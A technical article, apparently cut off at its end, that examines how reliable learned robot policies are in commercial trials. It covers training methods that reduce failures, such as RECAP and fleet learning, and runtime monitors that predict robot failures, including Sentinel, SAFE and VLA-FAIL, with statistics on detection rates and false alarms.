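Reports disagree about how many napkins the Dyna arms folded. SiliconANGLE gives more than 700, Kaye's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* gives more than 800, and Pierce's *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (2025) gives more than 850. Five failures in 800 folds are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 1.5%. A restaurant that needs 800 napkins a day might therefore average anywhere from two to twelve badly folded ones a day.

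Running for 24 hours without an intervention is also weak evidence of reliability, because it shows with 95% confidence only that the MTBI is above eight hours. A robot with an MTBI of exactly eight hours would complete about one day in twenty without an intervention, and a company that films several days can choose to publish only that day.

Choosing the best shift inflates a percentage in the same way. If a packing robot averages 92% autonomy, with a standard deviation of two points between shifts, the best of fifty shifts would reach about 96.5%. Nothing suggests that Ultra picked its shift this way, but a buyer should ask for every shift in a month, including those that ended early.

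Xiaomi's March trial lasted three hours. At one attempt per 76-second cycle, that is about 142 attempts, which gives the 90.2% success rate a confidence interval from 84% to 94%. The rise to 98% by July is too large to be chance if the July figure rests on a similar number of attempts or more. The remaining gap between the robot's 98% and people's 99% is harder to establish, because detecting a true difference of that size takes about 2,300 cycles from the robot and as many from people. At the March pace, 2,300 cycles would fill six eight-hour shifts. humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi did not give the number of parts handled, the cycle time, the uptime or the level of autonomy.

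### The work around the robot

The count leaves out some human work because the developer planned for it. At Amazon, a person takes items out of plastic totes, rejects damaged goods and liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. Each of these workers feeds three robots. If each robot stows 224 items an hour, that makes 672 items per feeder, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. The comparison leaves out technicians and the items that people must stow because the robots cannot. But it shows how a robot that is slightly slower than a person can save labour even if it needs someone to feed it all day.

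TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* notes that people have assisted or remotely controlled some robots that companies presented as autonomous. Remote help is a legitimate way to run a robot, and Ultra and Weave both disclose it. It misleads buyers only when they think the learned policy does all the work, because they then don't expect the cost of the helpers' wages.

A success rate can also leave out hardware downtime, because a robot under repair attempts no tasks. A robot that succeeds in 98% of its cycles but spends one working day in ten under repair completes about 88% of the planned work. Figure described its hardware failures at BMW as minimal and named the forearm as the part that failed most. The forearm has three joints in a tight, hot space, and Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from it in the next model, Figure 03. TechNode's *Xiaomi says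 humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, had said in March that mean time between failures was improving. A buyer would need that time in hours and the average repair time to calculate the lost production.

### Targets and speeds

Figure published three targets for its robot at BMW. The robot had to complete a cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, place all three sheet-metal parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and work without anyone pausing or resetting it. Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

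The published totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars. Over 1,250 hours, that is one cycle every 150 seconds, or 56% of the rate that continuous 84-second cycles would have allowed. The robot may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, working more slowly in the early months, or standing still after faults, but the totals don't show which. They do show endurance, since 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour shifts, which agrees with Figure's mention of six months of daily running. The other months of the project evidently went on preparation and testing.

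The totals also don't show how the robot compares with a person. Centrum.cz calculates that the same output comes to just under 72 parts an hour, and notes that carmakers hardly ever publish cycle times for people and humanoids side by side.

UBTech, which is more candid than most companies about performance, estimates that its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a person. Running nonstop for 24 hours, the robot would do what a person does in about seven hours at 30%, or twelve at 50%. UBTech aims for 80% by 2027, and an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets told the Financial Times that this could be enough for a factory because robots need no breaks or holidays. That argument holds only if the robot can run overnight unattended, so a slow robot needs a long MTBI more than a fast one does.

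The napkin-folding robot arms also make up for low speed with long hours. In 24 hours at 60% of human speed, they do about 14 hours of a person's work. But 800 napkins in 24 hours is one every 108 seconds, which implies that the person in the comparison took about 65 seconds per napkin. The arms had to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. A practised restaurant worker could probably do this in less than 65 seconds, which would put the robot's relative speed below 60%.

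Amazon's comparison is more useful because it comes from the same floor of the same warehouse in March 2025, but the robot and the people still do different work. The robot picks the item that best fits the available space from a buffer of 32, while people handle the awkward items it cannot take. The robot also does more of the work on overhead shelves, so people do less reaching, which may speed them up.

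### The bar that conventional automation sets

A conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed movement. The factory removes most of the variation before the robot starts, using feeders and fixtures to present each part in the same place. The remaining failures are mostly wear and breakage, which classical reliability engineering handles well.

The pace of the line determines how rare failures have to be. A carmaker quoted in Roland Berger's *Leaner, faster, more stable* builds a car every 60 seconds and regards every second of downtime as a loss. A station there that succeeds 98% of the time would fail every 50 minutes on average. If the line has a hundred stations and stops whenever one of them fails, limiting it to one stop per eight-hour shift means each station can fail only once in 48,000 cycles, a success rate of 99.998%. Real lines have buffers between stations, and a robot may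 have time for a second try, so the required success rate for a single attempt is lower, but it is still far above any in the table.

Xiaomi's robot would run about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift at its March pace. CHIP calculates that, at a 98% success rate, it would fail nearly eight times per shift, compared with fewer than four times for people at 99%. The robot takes a nut from an automatic feeder and puts it in a fixture, and the station then tightens it. Failures arise because the nut has internal grooves that must line up, the robot does not always grip it the same way, and the magnetic positioning pin can pull it askew.

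According to CHIP, an ordinary industrial arm could also load these nuts, probably faster, more cheaply and more accurately. The case for a humanoid is that it can move to another job without anyone rebuilding the station. Xiaomi has given its robot two more tasks, sorting flexible side panels and folding empty parts bins, and reports 90% success on each. Raising the success rate on the nut task from 90% to 98% took four months. With a newer model, Xiaomi reports an overall success rate of 75% on four other tasks, including packing phones and loading laundry, after an average of fewer than ten hours of demonstrations per task. A learned robot can evidently start a new job quickly, but it is much less reliable at first, and the factory has to deal with the failures until it improves.

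This is why learned robots have so far mostly worked alongside conventional machines instead of replacing them. At BMW, the humanoid loaded parts for six-axis industrial robots to weld. Amazon's system surrounds its learned components with conveyors and single-purpose machines, which Hudson and colleagues chose partly because each is more reliable at its one task. They also arranged the work so that some failures hardly matter. The machine that turns items to the right angle needs to succeed only 98% of the time, because it can try again or send the item back. If an item catches on its way into a bin, the gripper's conveyor belts reverse to retrieve it. Renault operates 11,000 conventional robots and, according to Centrum.cz, wants ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026.

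### Jobs that already earn money

Ultra describes its warehouse robots as revenue-generating, and Weave folds laundry for paying businesses. Dyna has robots in hotels, laundries and restaurants, where they run up to 16 hours a day, according to heise. Faisal (2026), in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*, cites a Business Insider report that the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung began rolling out Dyna's robots in August 2026, after they had folded nearly 1,600 napkins a day. That is about twice the output of the 2025 test, though the comparison depends on how many robots folded them and for how long.

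In these jobs the robot stays at one station and repeats one kind of task. The objects vary too much in shape or softness for conventional automation, which follows a fixed program. Mistakes are easy to see and fix, since a person can refold a napkin or correct an order before it leaves the building. No other machine has to wait for each item, so a robot can make up for slow work by running for long hours. Robots loading nuts at Xiaomi and sheet metal at BMW can't make up time this way, because the next machine needs the part on time.

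Robots that earn revenue don't necessarily pay for themselves. Centrum.cz found that nobody had publicly demonstrated a return on investment from humanoids on an assembly line, and the same calculation for a packing or folding robot would have to include the cost of its remote helpers. Robot sales are even weaker evidence of a return. UBTech delivered 500 humanoids in 2025, but Jacobs reports that most humanoid deployments in China are still state-funded pilots and concept tests.

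Dyna is now trying to automate a whole job instead of one task. Its wheeled robot Taku, introduced in September 2026, loads and empties washing machines and dryers, folds the towels and puts them on shelves. The company argues that a robot that needs someone to feed it, tidy up and reset it just creates a new job looking after the robot. According to World Journal's *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾*, one laundry cycle has about 79 steps and 13 decisions, and Dyna claims up to an hour of autonomous work. If the steps were independent and Taku could not retry them, each would have to succeed 99.87% of the time for 90% of cycles to finish. Taku therefore has to pick up towels it drops and press a button again if the first press did not register.

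## Can training remove failures and teach recovery?

Taku can pick up a dropped towel only if its training covered dropped towels, and ordinary demonstrations seldom include such mishaps. A person steers the arm to a mug, puts the mug on a shelf and ends the recording. The recordings don't show what to do when the gripper misses the mug, so a policy trained on them tends to carry on to the shelf with an empty gripper, as the SO-101 arms did in Yu and Qiu's tests.

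The robot's own runs contain many mistakes, and a policy that copies those runs learns to repeat them, as Physical Intelligence (2025) points out in *π*0.6*, a post about its model of that name. Developers therefore need either recordings of people recovering from mistakes or a way to mark which of the robot's own actions were worth repeating.

### Recording the awkward moments

Habilis-β, the model in the conveyor-packing test, trains on human recordings. It first trains, without any instruction, on play data in which people regrasp objects, move them around and fix small errors. This data covers many situations that clean demonstrations leave out. The model then trains on about ten hours of cyclic recordings of the job itself.

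The same data also helped rival models, as the conveyor results showed. In simulation, π0.5's success rate rose from 47.8% to 69.3%. GR00T N1.5's rose only from 0.5% to 2.1%, so the data did little for a policy that could barely do the tasks.

*Habilis-β* does not test play data and cyclic data separately, so it is unclear which matters more. It also describes the ordinary data in two ways, once as a standard dataset and once as the cyclic recordings without the play data. The developers did not count slips and recoveries, so the gain may come partly from the robot slipping less often.

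### Tracing a failure to its demonstrations

Some demonstrations do harm. *CUPID* (2025), which forms a chapter of Agia's dissertation, presents a way to find them. It uses influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Let θ be the policy's parameters, J its expected return (the success rate, if a success scores 1 and a failure 0), ℓᵢ the training loss on demonstration i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. In its general form, the estimate is

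influence of demonstration i ≈ −∇J(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

−H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ is how the parameters would shift if demonstration i had more weight, and ∇J measures whether that shift makes success more or less likely. The developer estimates ∇J from a set of successful and failed evaluation rollouts. They can then delete the demonstrations with the most harmful scores, or choose from a new batch the ones that should help most.

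Agia tested the method on demonstrations of mixed quality, on data that contained both robust and fragile ways of doing a task, and on data with misleading coincidences. An example of such a coincidence would be a mug that always goes left in the recordings when the tablecloth is blue. Agia reports that the method consistently identified the demonstrations that drove performance. But it can only trace failures that occur in its evaluation rollouts, and deleting bad demonstrations can't add a recovery that nobody recorded.

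### Letting a person take over

A person can record recoveries from a policy's own mistakes by watching it work and taking over when it goes wrong. The corrections are then added to the training data. This version of DAgger is called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) because the person decides when to step in.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), AgiBot's G2 robots averaged 36.3% success across five tasks after training on demonstrations alone, and 81.0% after adding corrections from several robots. The tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing a stool together and packing a phone with its accessories.

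More corrections did not always help. On the three hardest tasks, corrections from a single robot could leave the policy worse than before, perhaps because it adapted too closely to one robot and one operator's habits. As more robots joined, the gains levelled off for phone charging and phone packing and partly reversed for the stool task. Operators may have been unable to watch so many robots closely enough.

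Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, found similarly uneven results across eight tasks. HG-DAgger raised the score for packing shoes from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowered the score for making tea from 0.64 to 0.60. They suspect that human corrections are too inconsistent and cover too few situations.

### How RECAP learns from its own attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combine human corrections with reinforcement learning in RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), the method used to train the specialists that π0.7 roughly matched. They argue that corrections fix large mistakes but are unreliable for finer points such as speed, because a person taking over disrupts the run and even experts intervene inconsistently.

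One round of RECAP works as follows:

1. Robots attempt the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who takes over after mistakes. People label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. Software assigns rewards. Every step costs 1 point. The last step costs nothing if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty, C, if it failed.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the current camera images and the instruction.
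4. The value function's predictions give every action a score, called its advantage, and software turns this score into a text label.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input.

With these rewards, the value of a situation on the way to success is minus the number of steps left. A situation that usually ends in failure has a much lower value. The value function predicts a distribution over 201 possible values. Amin and colleagues scale the values by the length of the longest attempt at each task so that long and short tasks are comparable.

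The advantage compares what happened with what the value function expected:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + V(situation N steps later) − V(situation now)

In training on a specific task, N is 50 steps, or one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to go and, one second later, 900. The advantage, before scaling, is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made two seconds' worth of progress in one. If the gripper closes on air and the prediction stays at 1,000, the advantage is −50.

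A value function can identify a mistake long before its consequences appear. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handle that holds the coffee) at a bad angle and later cannot insert it. If the value function has learned that such grasps lead to failure, its value drops at the grasp, so the grasp gets the bad score instead of the insertion.

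An action gets the label "Advantage: positive" if its score exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already successful but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the expert was right. During deployment, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

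The policy trains without the label 30% of the time, so the same guidance setting as in Habilis-β and π0.7 can strengthen the label's effect at run time. Amin and colleagues use this guidance only moderately. In each round, they retrain both networks from the original pre-trained versions on all the task's data so far, because continuing from the last round's versions risks gradual drift.

The label appears to be a good way to use the data. Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same recordings with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, and both methods had much lower throughput than RECAP on T-shirts and shorts.

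### What RECAP achieved

The table compares the final policies with the same model after it had trained only on demonstrations for the task. All the figures come from Physical Intelligence.

| Task | Time limit | Trials alone | Trials with corrections | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round, two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
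| Diverse laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round | Throughput doubled, success about 90% |

In most of the box assembly failures, the robot ran out of time. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

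The company also ran the robots for long periods. Amin and colleagues report that one made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, but the company's post puts the run at 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Neither account gives the number of drinks or failures. With a success rate a little above 90%, nearly one double espresso in ten could have gone wrong, so the run is better evidence of endurance than of consistency. Another robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Even if none failed, that would only show a failure rate below about 5%.

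Amin and colleagues also tried to remove a single known failure, in which a policy that folded T-shirts often left the collar face down. They laid one orange T-shirt flat in a position that often caused this mistake, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

The RECAP paper concludes that the method can remove a specific failure through reinforcement learning alone, without human corrections. But its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment, alongside about 1,000 without. The result is good evidence that RECAP can nearly eliminate a frequent failure in a fixed setting, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from human corrections.

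Two other teams have since tested their own versions of RECAP as baselines for newer methods. Wang and colleagues measured an average score of 0.85 over their eight tasks, up from 0.76 after training on demonstrations. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one round of RECAP raised average success from 81.0% to about 86% but lowered it on phone packing from 79.2% to 75.0%. Neither team used the original model, and both had more reason to tune their own methods than RECAP. Still, the results suggest that RECAP's gains carry over to other robots, though not to every task.

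### Learning from a whole fleet

A larger fleet produces more mistakes to learn from. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that trains a policy while robots use it. Increasing the fleet from one robot to four raised the success rate after three hours from 80.5% to 92.5%.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at AgiBot, trained one policy on 16 robots that restocked shelves, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. A critic learned from successes, failures and interventions, and training shifted the policy toward movements the critic rated higher. The robots received policy updates as they worked. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, the average score was 0.95.

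On the four long tasks, where the policy averaged 0.91, trained evaluators scored every step and gave only half a point if the robot needed a second try. The score is therefore not quite a success rate, because a robot that slips and recovers scores lower than one that never slips, even if both complete the task.

The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* needs no new corrections. It starts with a policy already trained on demonstrations and corrections. The robots then run autonomously while operators label each attempt a success or failure and reset the scene.

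A failure label doesn't show which movement went wrong. The software therefore takes a clip of up to three seconds from each failed run, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. It searches the fleet's successful runs for the ten stretches that most resemble this clip in camera images and joint positions, and adds a second of movement before and after each. The policy then trains on these successful stretches more often, and never imitates the failed movements. For example, if one robot fumbles the charging cable, the policy trains more on another robot's successful handling of a cable in a similar position.

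The next table gives the failures in 120 trials per task, split between two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots used in training | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 25 | 2 |

The policy's average failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%, compared with about 19% for six people who operated the robots remotely on the same tasks. This is the strongest evidence so far that robots can remove most of their own failures when people supply only labels and resets.

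The search for relevant successes is essential. On phone packing with 16 robots, the full method improved the policy from 79.2% to 86.7%, while training on successful runs chosen at random lowered it to 64.2%. With eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools, perhaps because the smaller fleet had not recorded enough varied successes. A customer with a handful of robots may therefore do better with corrections, or by pooling data with other customers.

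### How far the gains go

All these methods have fewer failures to learn from as the policy improves. A policy that fails 40% of the time produces 100 failures in 250 attempts, but one that fails once in a thousand needs 100,000 attempts. The phone-packing robots completed about one attempt every four minutes. At that pace, 100,000 attempts would take one robot nine months running nonstop, or a fleet of 96 just under three days, and people would have to label every outcome. The 100 failures might also have dozens of different causes, leaving only a few examples of each. Developers can collect more examples by staging a failure repeatedly, as in the collar experiment, but only once they know about it.

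Removing one failure can also introduce another, because every update changes the whole policy. For example, box-assembly throughput dropped after one round, and tea-making scores fell while shoe packing improved, although the fall in tea-making scores was small enough to be chance. None of these studies reports whether the updated policies failed on particular cases that the old ones had handled, which a regression set would show.

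Another risk is that RECAP's reward trades speed against failure at a fixed rate. Suppose a hasty grasp saves one second (50 steps) and the developer sets the failure penalty C at 6,000 steps (two minutes). The hasty grasp then earns a higher average reward as long as it raises the chance of failure by less than 0.83 percentage points (50 / 6,000). That tradeoff is reasonable if a failure wastes two minutes of someone's time, but not if it breaks the espresso machine. The penalty is also the same for every failed attempt at a task, whether the robot spilled hot coffee or finished a few seconds late.

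In the published results, success rates rose or held steady while the robots got faster, so there is no sign that RECAP gained speed by failing more often. But those results don't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, and Wang and colleagues list among their method's limitations that it doesn't explicitly address safety.

No study here shows the gains continuing to very low failure rates. The best result was one failure in 120 trials of flower arranging, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 4.6%. The policy had failed only twice in 120 trials before the extra training. Even a perfect score in 120 trials would have shown only that the rate was below 2.5%.

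In the phone-packing trials, increasing the number of robots from 16 to 96, each working for the same time, reduced failures from 16 in 120 trials to 2, an eightfold drop for six times the data. If failures kept falling at that pace, reaching one in a thousand would take about eleven times as much data as the 96 robots collected, or a day's work from roughly 1,100 robots. That estimate depends on only two failures in the larger fleet, and it may well be optimistic because the remaining failures are probably the rare kinds that provide the fewest examples.

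## Can a robot tell that it is about to fail?

The failures that remain after training are rare and varied, so a deployed robot needs a way to detect them as they happen. A runtime monitor watches a policy during a rollout and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that the robot can stop, ask for help or switch to a fallback. This is harder than grading finished runs with a vision-language model, because the monitor has to decide before the run is over.

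Monitors differ mainly in what they track. Some compare the policy's planned movements, some analyse its internal computations, some analyse the camera images, and some predict what should happen next and check whether it does. Only some need failed runs for training. Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which it raises an alarm at any point, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does.

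### How Sentinel works

Sentinel, which Agia presents in the same dissertation as the data-curation method, runs two monitors side by side. The first compares successive action chunks. Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements, executes eight and then predicts again. The last eight movements of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. When a task is going well, the two plans for those moments should roughly agree. If the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the arm may well hit it.

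Comparing one old plan with one new plan can mislead, because many policies choose at random between several good ways of doing a task. Sentinel therefore draws a whole batch of chunks at each step and measures how far apart the old and new batches are as distributions. If Dᵢ is that distance at the i-th replanning, the score after j replannings is

score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed threshold.

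Suppose normal disagreement adds 1 point per replanning, successful runs take about 40 replannings, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 48. If the plans become erratic after the tenth replanning and each later one adds 5 points, the alarm sounds at the 18th. Adding up the distances lets the monitor catch slight but persistent jitter, and one odd replanning does not set it off. However, a run that is merely slow also triggers the alarm, at the 49th replanning.

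Some policies fail without jitter, stalling or neatly placing the object in the wrong spot. For these cases, Sentinel's second monitor uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia considers this delay acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

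In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, the plan comparison detected 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 6%, and the vision-language model detected 77% with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Together they detected every failure, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13%, since either monitor can raise a false alarm. In a second set of tests, which Agia designed to produce mostly steady failures, the plan comparison detected only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised that to 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms.

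The box task also shows why detecting unusual scenes is not enough to predict failure. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Monitors that only measured how much the images differed from those of earlier successful runs raised an alarm every time the policy succeeded with these boxes.

Agia tested Sentinel in ten failed and ten successful runs of a real robot whose task was to push a chair under a table. Sentinel caught all ten failures, on average 9.6 seconds into the run, and raised one false alarm. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%, and the true false-alarm rate could be between about 2% and 40%.

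### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. Most of these monitors set it by conformal prediction, a method that turns scores from past runs into a limit on the false-alarm rate. The developer collects n successful runs, records the highest score each one reached, and sorts the scores. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

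(n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

counting from the smallest. With 50 successful runs and a 5% target, that is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

If a new successful run is of the same kind as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 49th smallest of the old scores only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th score would raise this to 5.9%, which is over the target. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution.

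Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 successful runs to set the threshold. Agia had ten in the chair test. Even using the highest of those ten scores as the threshold would only guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs the developer might have collected. An unlucky set of 50 contains too few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. The true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 28% of sets of that size, and above 10% for about 3%. The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that produced random scores would meet the false-alarm target but detect almost no failures.

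The monitor's threshold mainly assumes that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the threshold is least trustworthy when conditions have changed, which is also when an operator most wants a monitor. If an operator moves the robot to a darker kitchen, its plans may become a little less steady even when it succeeds, and many successful runs may then score above anything in the calibration set. The promised 5% false-alarm rate no longer applies, and nobody can know the new rate without collecting more successful runs in the new kitchen.

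### Reading the policy's internal features

A VLA is meant to attempt tasks for which nobody has trained or calibrated a monitor. *SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor for such tasks. Before a VLA outputs a movement, its last layer contains a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what it has extracted from the images and the instruction. When the researchers plotted these features for one VLA in simulation, those from failed runs ended up in the same region, whatever the task.

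SAFE is a very small network that takes the features as input at every step and outputs a failure score. It trains on successful and failed runs of several tasks. People label each run as a success or a failure but don't have to mark when it went wrong. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas drawing ten plans for the comparison used in Sentinel made a VLA between 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. Agia's version draws many more plans.

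The researchers tested SAFE on simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They held back some tasks from training. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On held-back tasks in simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 78% and the best alternative averaged 74%. On the real arm, SAFE scored 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on the three held-back ones.

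*SAFE* reports its detection and false-alarm rates only as curves, but we can roughly estimate the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate from the ROC-AUC. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 78% means a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches about 29% of failures. At 64%, it catches about 13%. By this estimate, SAFE would miss most failures on an unfamiliar real task unless the operator accepted many more false alarms.

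The tests also confirmed the problem with thresholds. The researchers calibrated them on familiar tasks and then measured false alarms on unfamiliar ones. SAFE exceeded the false-alarm target on three of the five benchmarks, and none of the competing methods met it on all five.

One of the simulators ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue until the time limit, so a monitor could separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting seconds. To prevent this, the researchers judged all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one, a check that any claim about a monitor's accuracy needs.

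How well the comparison of successive plans worked depended on how the policy failed. With ten sampled plans per step, it reached a ROC-AUC of 85% on unfamiliar tasks for π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that tended to move the arm wildly when it failed. For π0 itself, it scored 48% on the same group of tasks, no better than guessing. It could not work for OpenVLA, which predicts one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans.

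### Monitors that need no failed runs

Collecting failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so several monitors learn only from successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared many of them in the FAIL-Detect study. According to *SAFE*, two methods that learn what normal data look like with a network did best. In one, random network distillation, a network learns to imitate a second, fixed network on familiar data, and a large imitation error indicates unfamiliar data. The other, logpZO, learns to convert familiar data into random noise, and unfamiliar data convert into noise of an unlikely size.

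FAIL-Detect tested only policies trained for a single task. The SAFE researchers adapted both methods to VLAs. Even with failed runs to learn from, the methods scored 66% and 71% on unfamiliar tasks in simulation. They scored 46% and 52% on unfamiliar tasks with the real arm, which made them practically useless there.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two cheap monitors that need no failed runs, for VLAs that a developer has fine-tuned on the task at hand. The first checks whether the VLA's last-layer features resemble those from its training data. If f is the current feature vector, μ the average over the training data and Σ the matrix that describes how the features vary together, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

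(f − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (f − μ)

This is a squared distance that gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. Each movement in a chunk has its own features, so the monitor calculates one distance per movement and uses the largest. Many VLAs start each prediction from random noise, which also alters the features. Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise every time so that only a change in the situation can change the score.

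Their second monitor compares overlapping plans, but uses only the single chunk that the policy produces anyway. It divides the disagreement by how far the arm is about to move, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more when the arm is inserting a part than when it is crossing the table. It also averages over recent steps, because a single change of plan may be reasonable. Together, the two monitors add one to three milliseconds to a prediction that takes 77 or 136 milliseconds, depending on the VLA.

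The tests covered two VLAs and six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each combination. The table gives results for five of the tasks, with thresholds set from 20 successful runs and a 5% target.

| Task | X-VLA, failures caught | X-VLA, false alarms | π0.5, failures caught | π0.5, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
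| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

In six of the ten cases, the false-alarm rate is above 5%, partly because each of the two monitors has its own 5% target, so together they may reach 10%. The calibration sets are also small. With 20 runs and a 5% target, the conformal threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. Seligmann and colleagues point out that one odd run can therefore make the threshold so high that the monitor misses failures. If all the runs are smooth, the threshold is low and the monitor raises more false alarms. Some of the rates are based on very few runs. X-VLA failed so often at Stack T that its 0% false-alarm rate there seems to come from a single successful run.

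On the mixer task with π0.5, a monitor that needs more computation than VLA-FAIL caught 77% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 33% and 0% for VLA-FAIL. It draws 32 plans at each step and measures how widely they are spread. Seligmann and colleagues could apply it only to recordings, because it is too slow to run on a working robot.

### Watching only the movements, or predicting the next state

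SAFE and VLA-FAIL need access to the inside of the policy, which a customer who rents a closed model doesn't have. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the movements that the policy sends to the robot. For each chunk of movements, it calculates the average squared disagreement with the previous chunk where the two overlap. It also calculates the overall size of the commanded movements, because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small network, with a summary of the instruction as its starting point, receives both numbers and the elapsed time and outputs a probability of failure. The network trains on successful and failed runs, 50 per task, and the monitor takes about three milliseconds per chunk.

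Huang and colleagues measured how well the monitor separated failures from successes after the first quarter of a run. On unfamiliar simulated tasks with four VLAs, its ROC-AUC was between 71% and 76%. The better-known version of SAFE scored between 59% and 71% on the same tests. On familiar tasks, SAFE did better with two of the four VLAs.

These scores are good for an alarm that comes so early. By the same bell-curve estimate, though, an alarm with a ROC-AUC of 74% catches about 23% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, or 45% at 15%. Huang and colleagues target a false-alarm rate of 15% by default.

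Other monitors predict what the robot should sense next and treat a large error as a warning. RAPT, which was designed for walking humanoids, uses recent readings and commands to predict joint positions and similar readings. Seligmann and colleagues adapted it to robot arms and tested it on four of their real tasks. Their score combined the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were real, and a perfect score was 1. With X-VLA, RAPT averaged 0.85 and VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94. With π0.5, the averages were 0.71 and 0.77. RAPT was slightly better on the drawer task but much worse with X-VLA in the kitchen. It predicts only the state of the robot's own body, so an arm that moves exactly as commanded produces no error, even if it has dropped the object.

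Predicting the eventual outcome would avoid that limitation. The output of RECAP's value function already drops when the robot makes a bad grasp, so a monitor could check for such drops while the robot works.

### Why most alarms can be false

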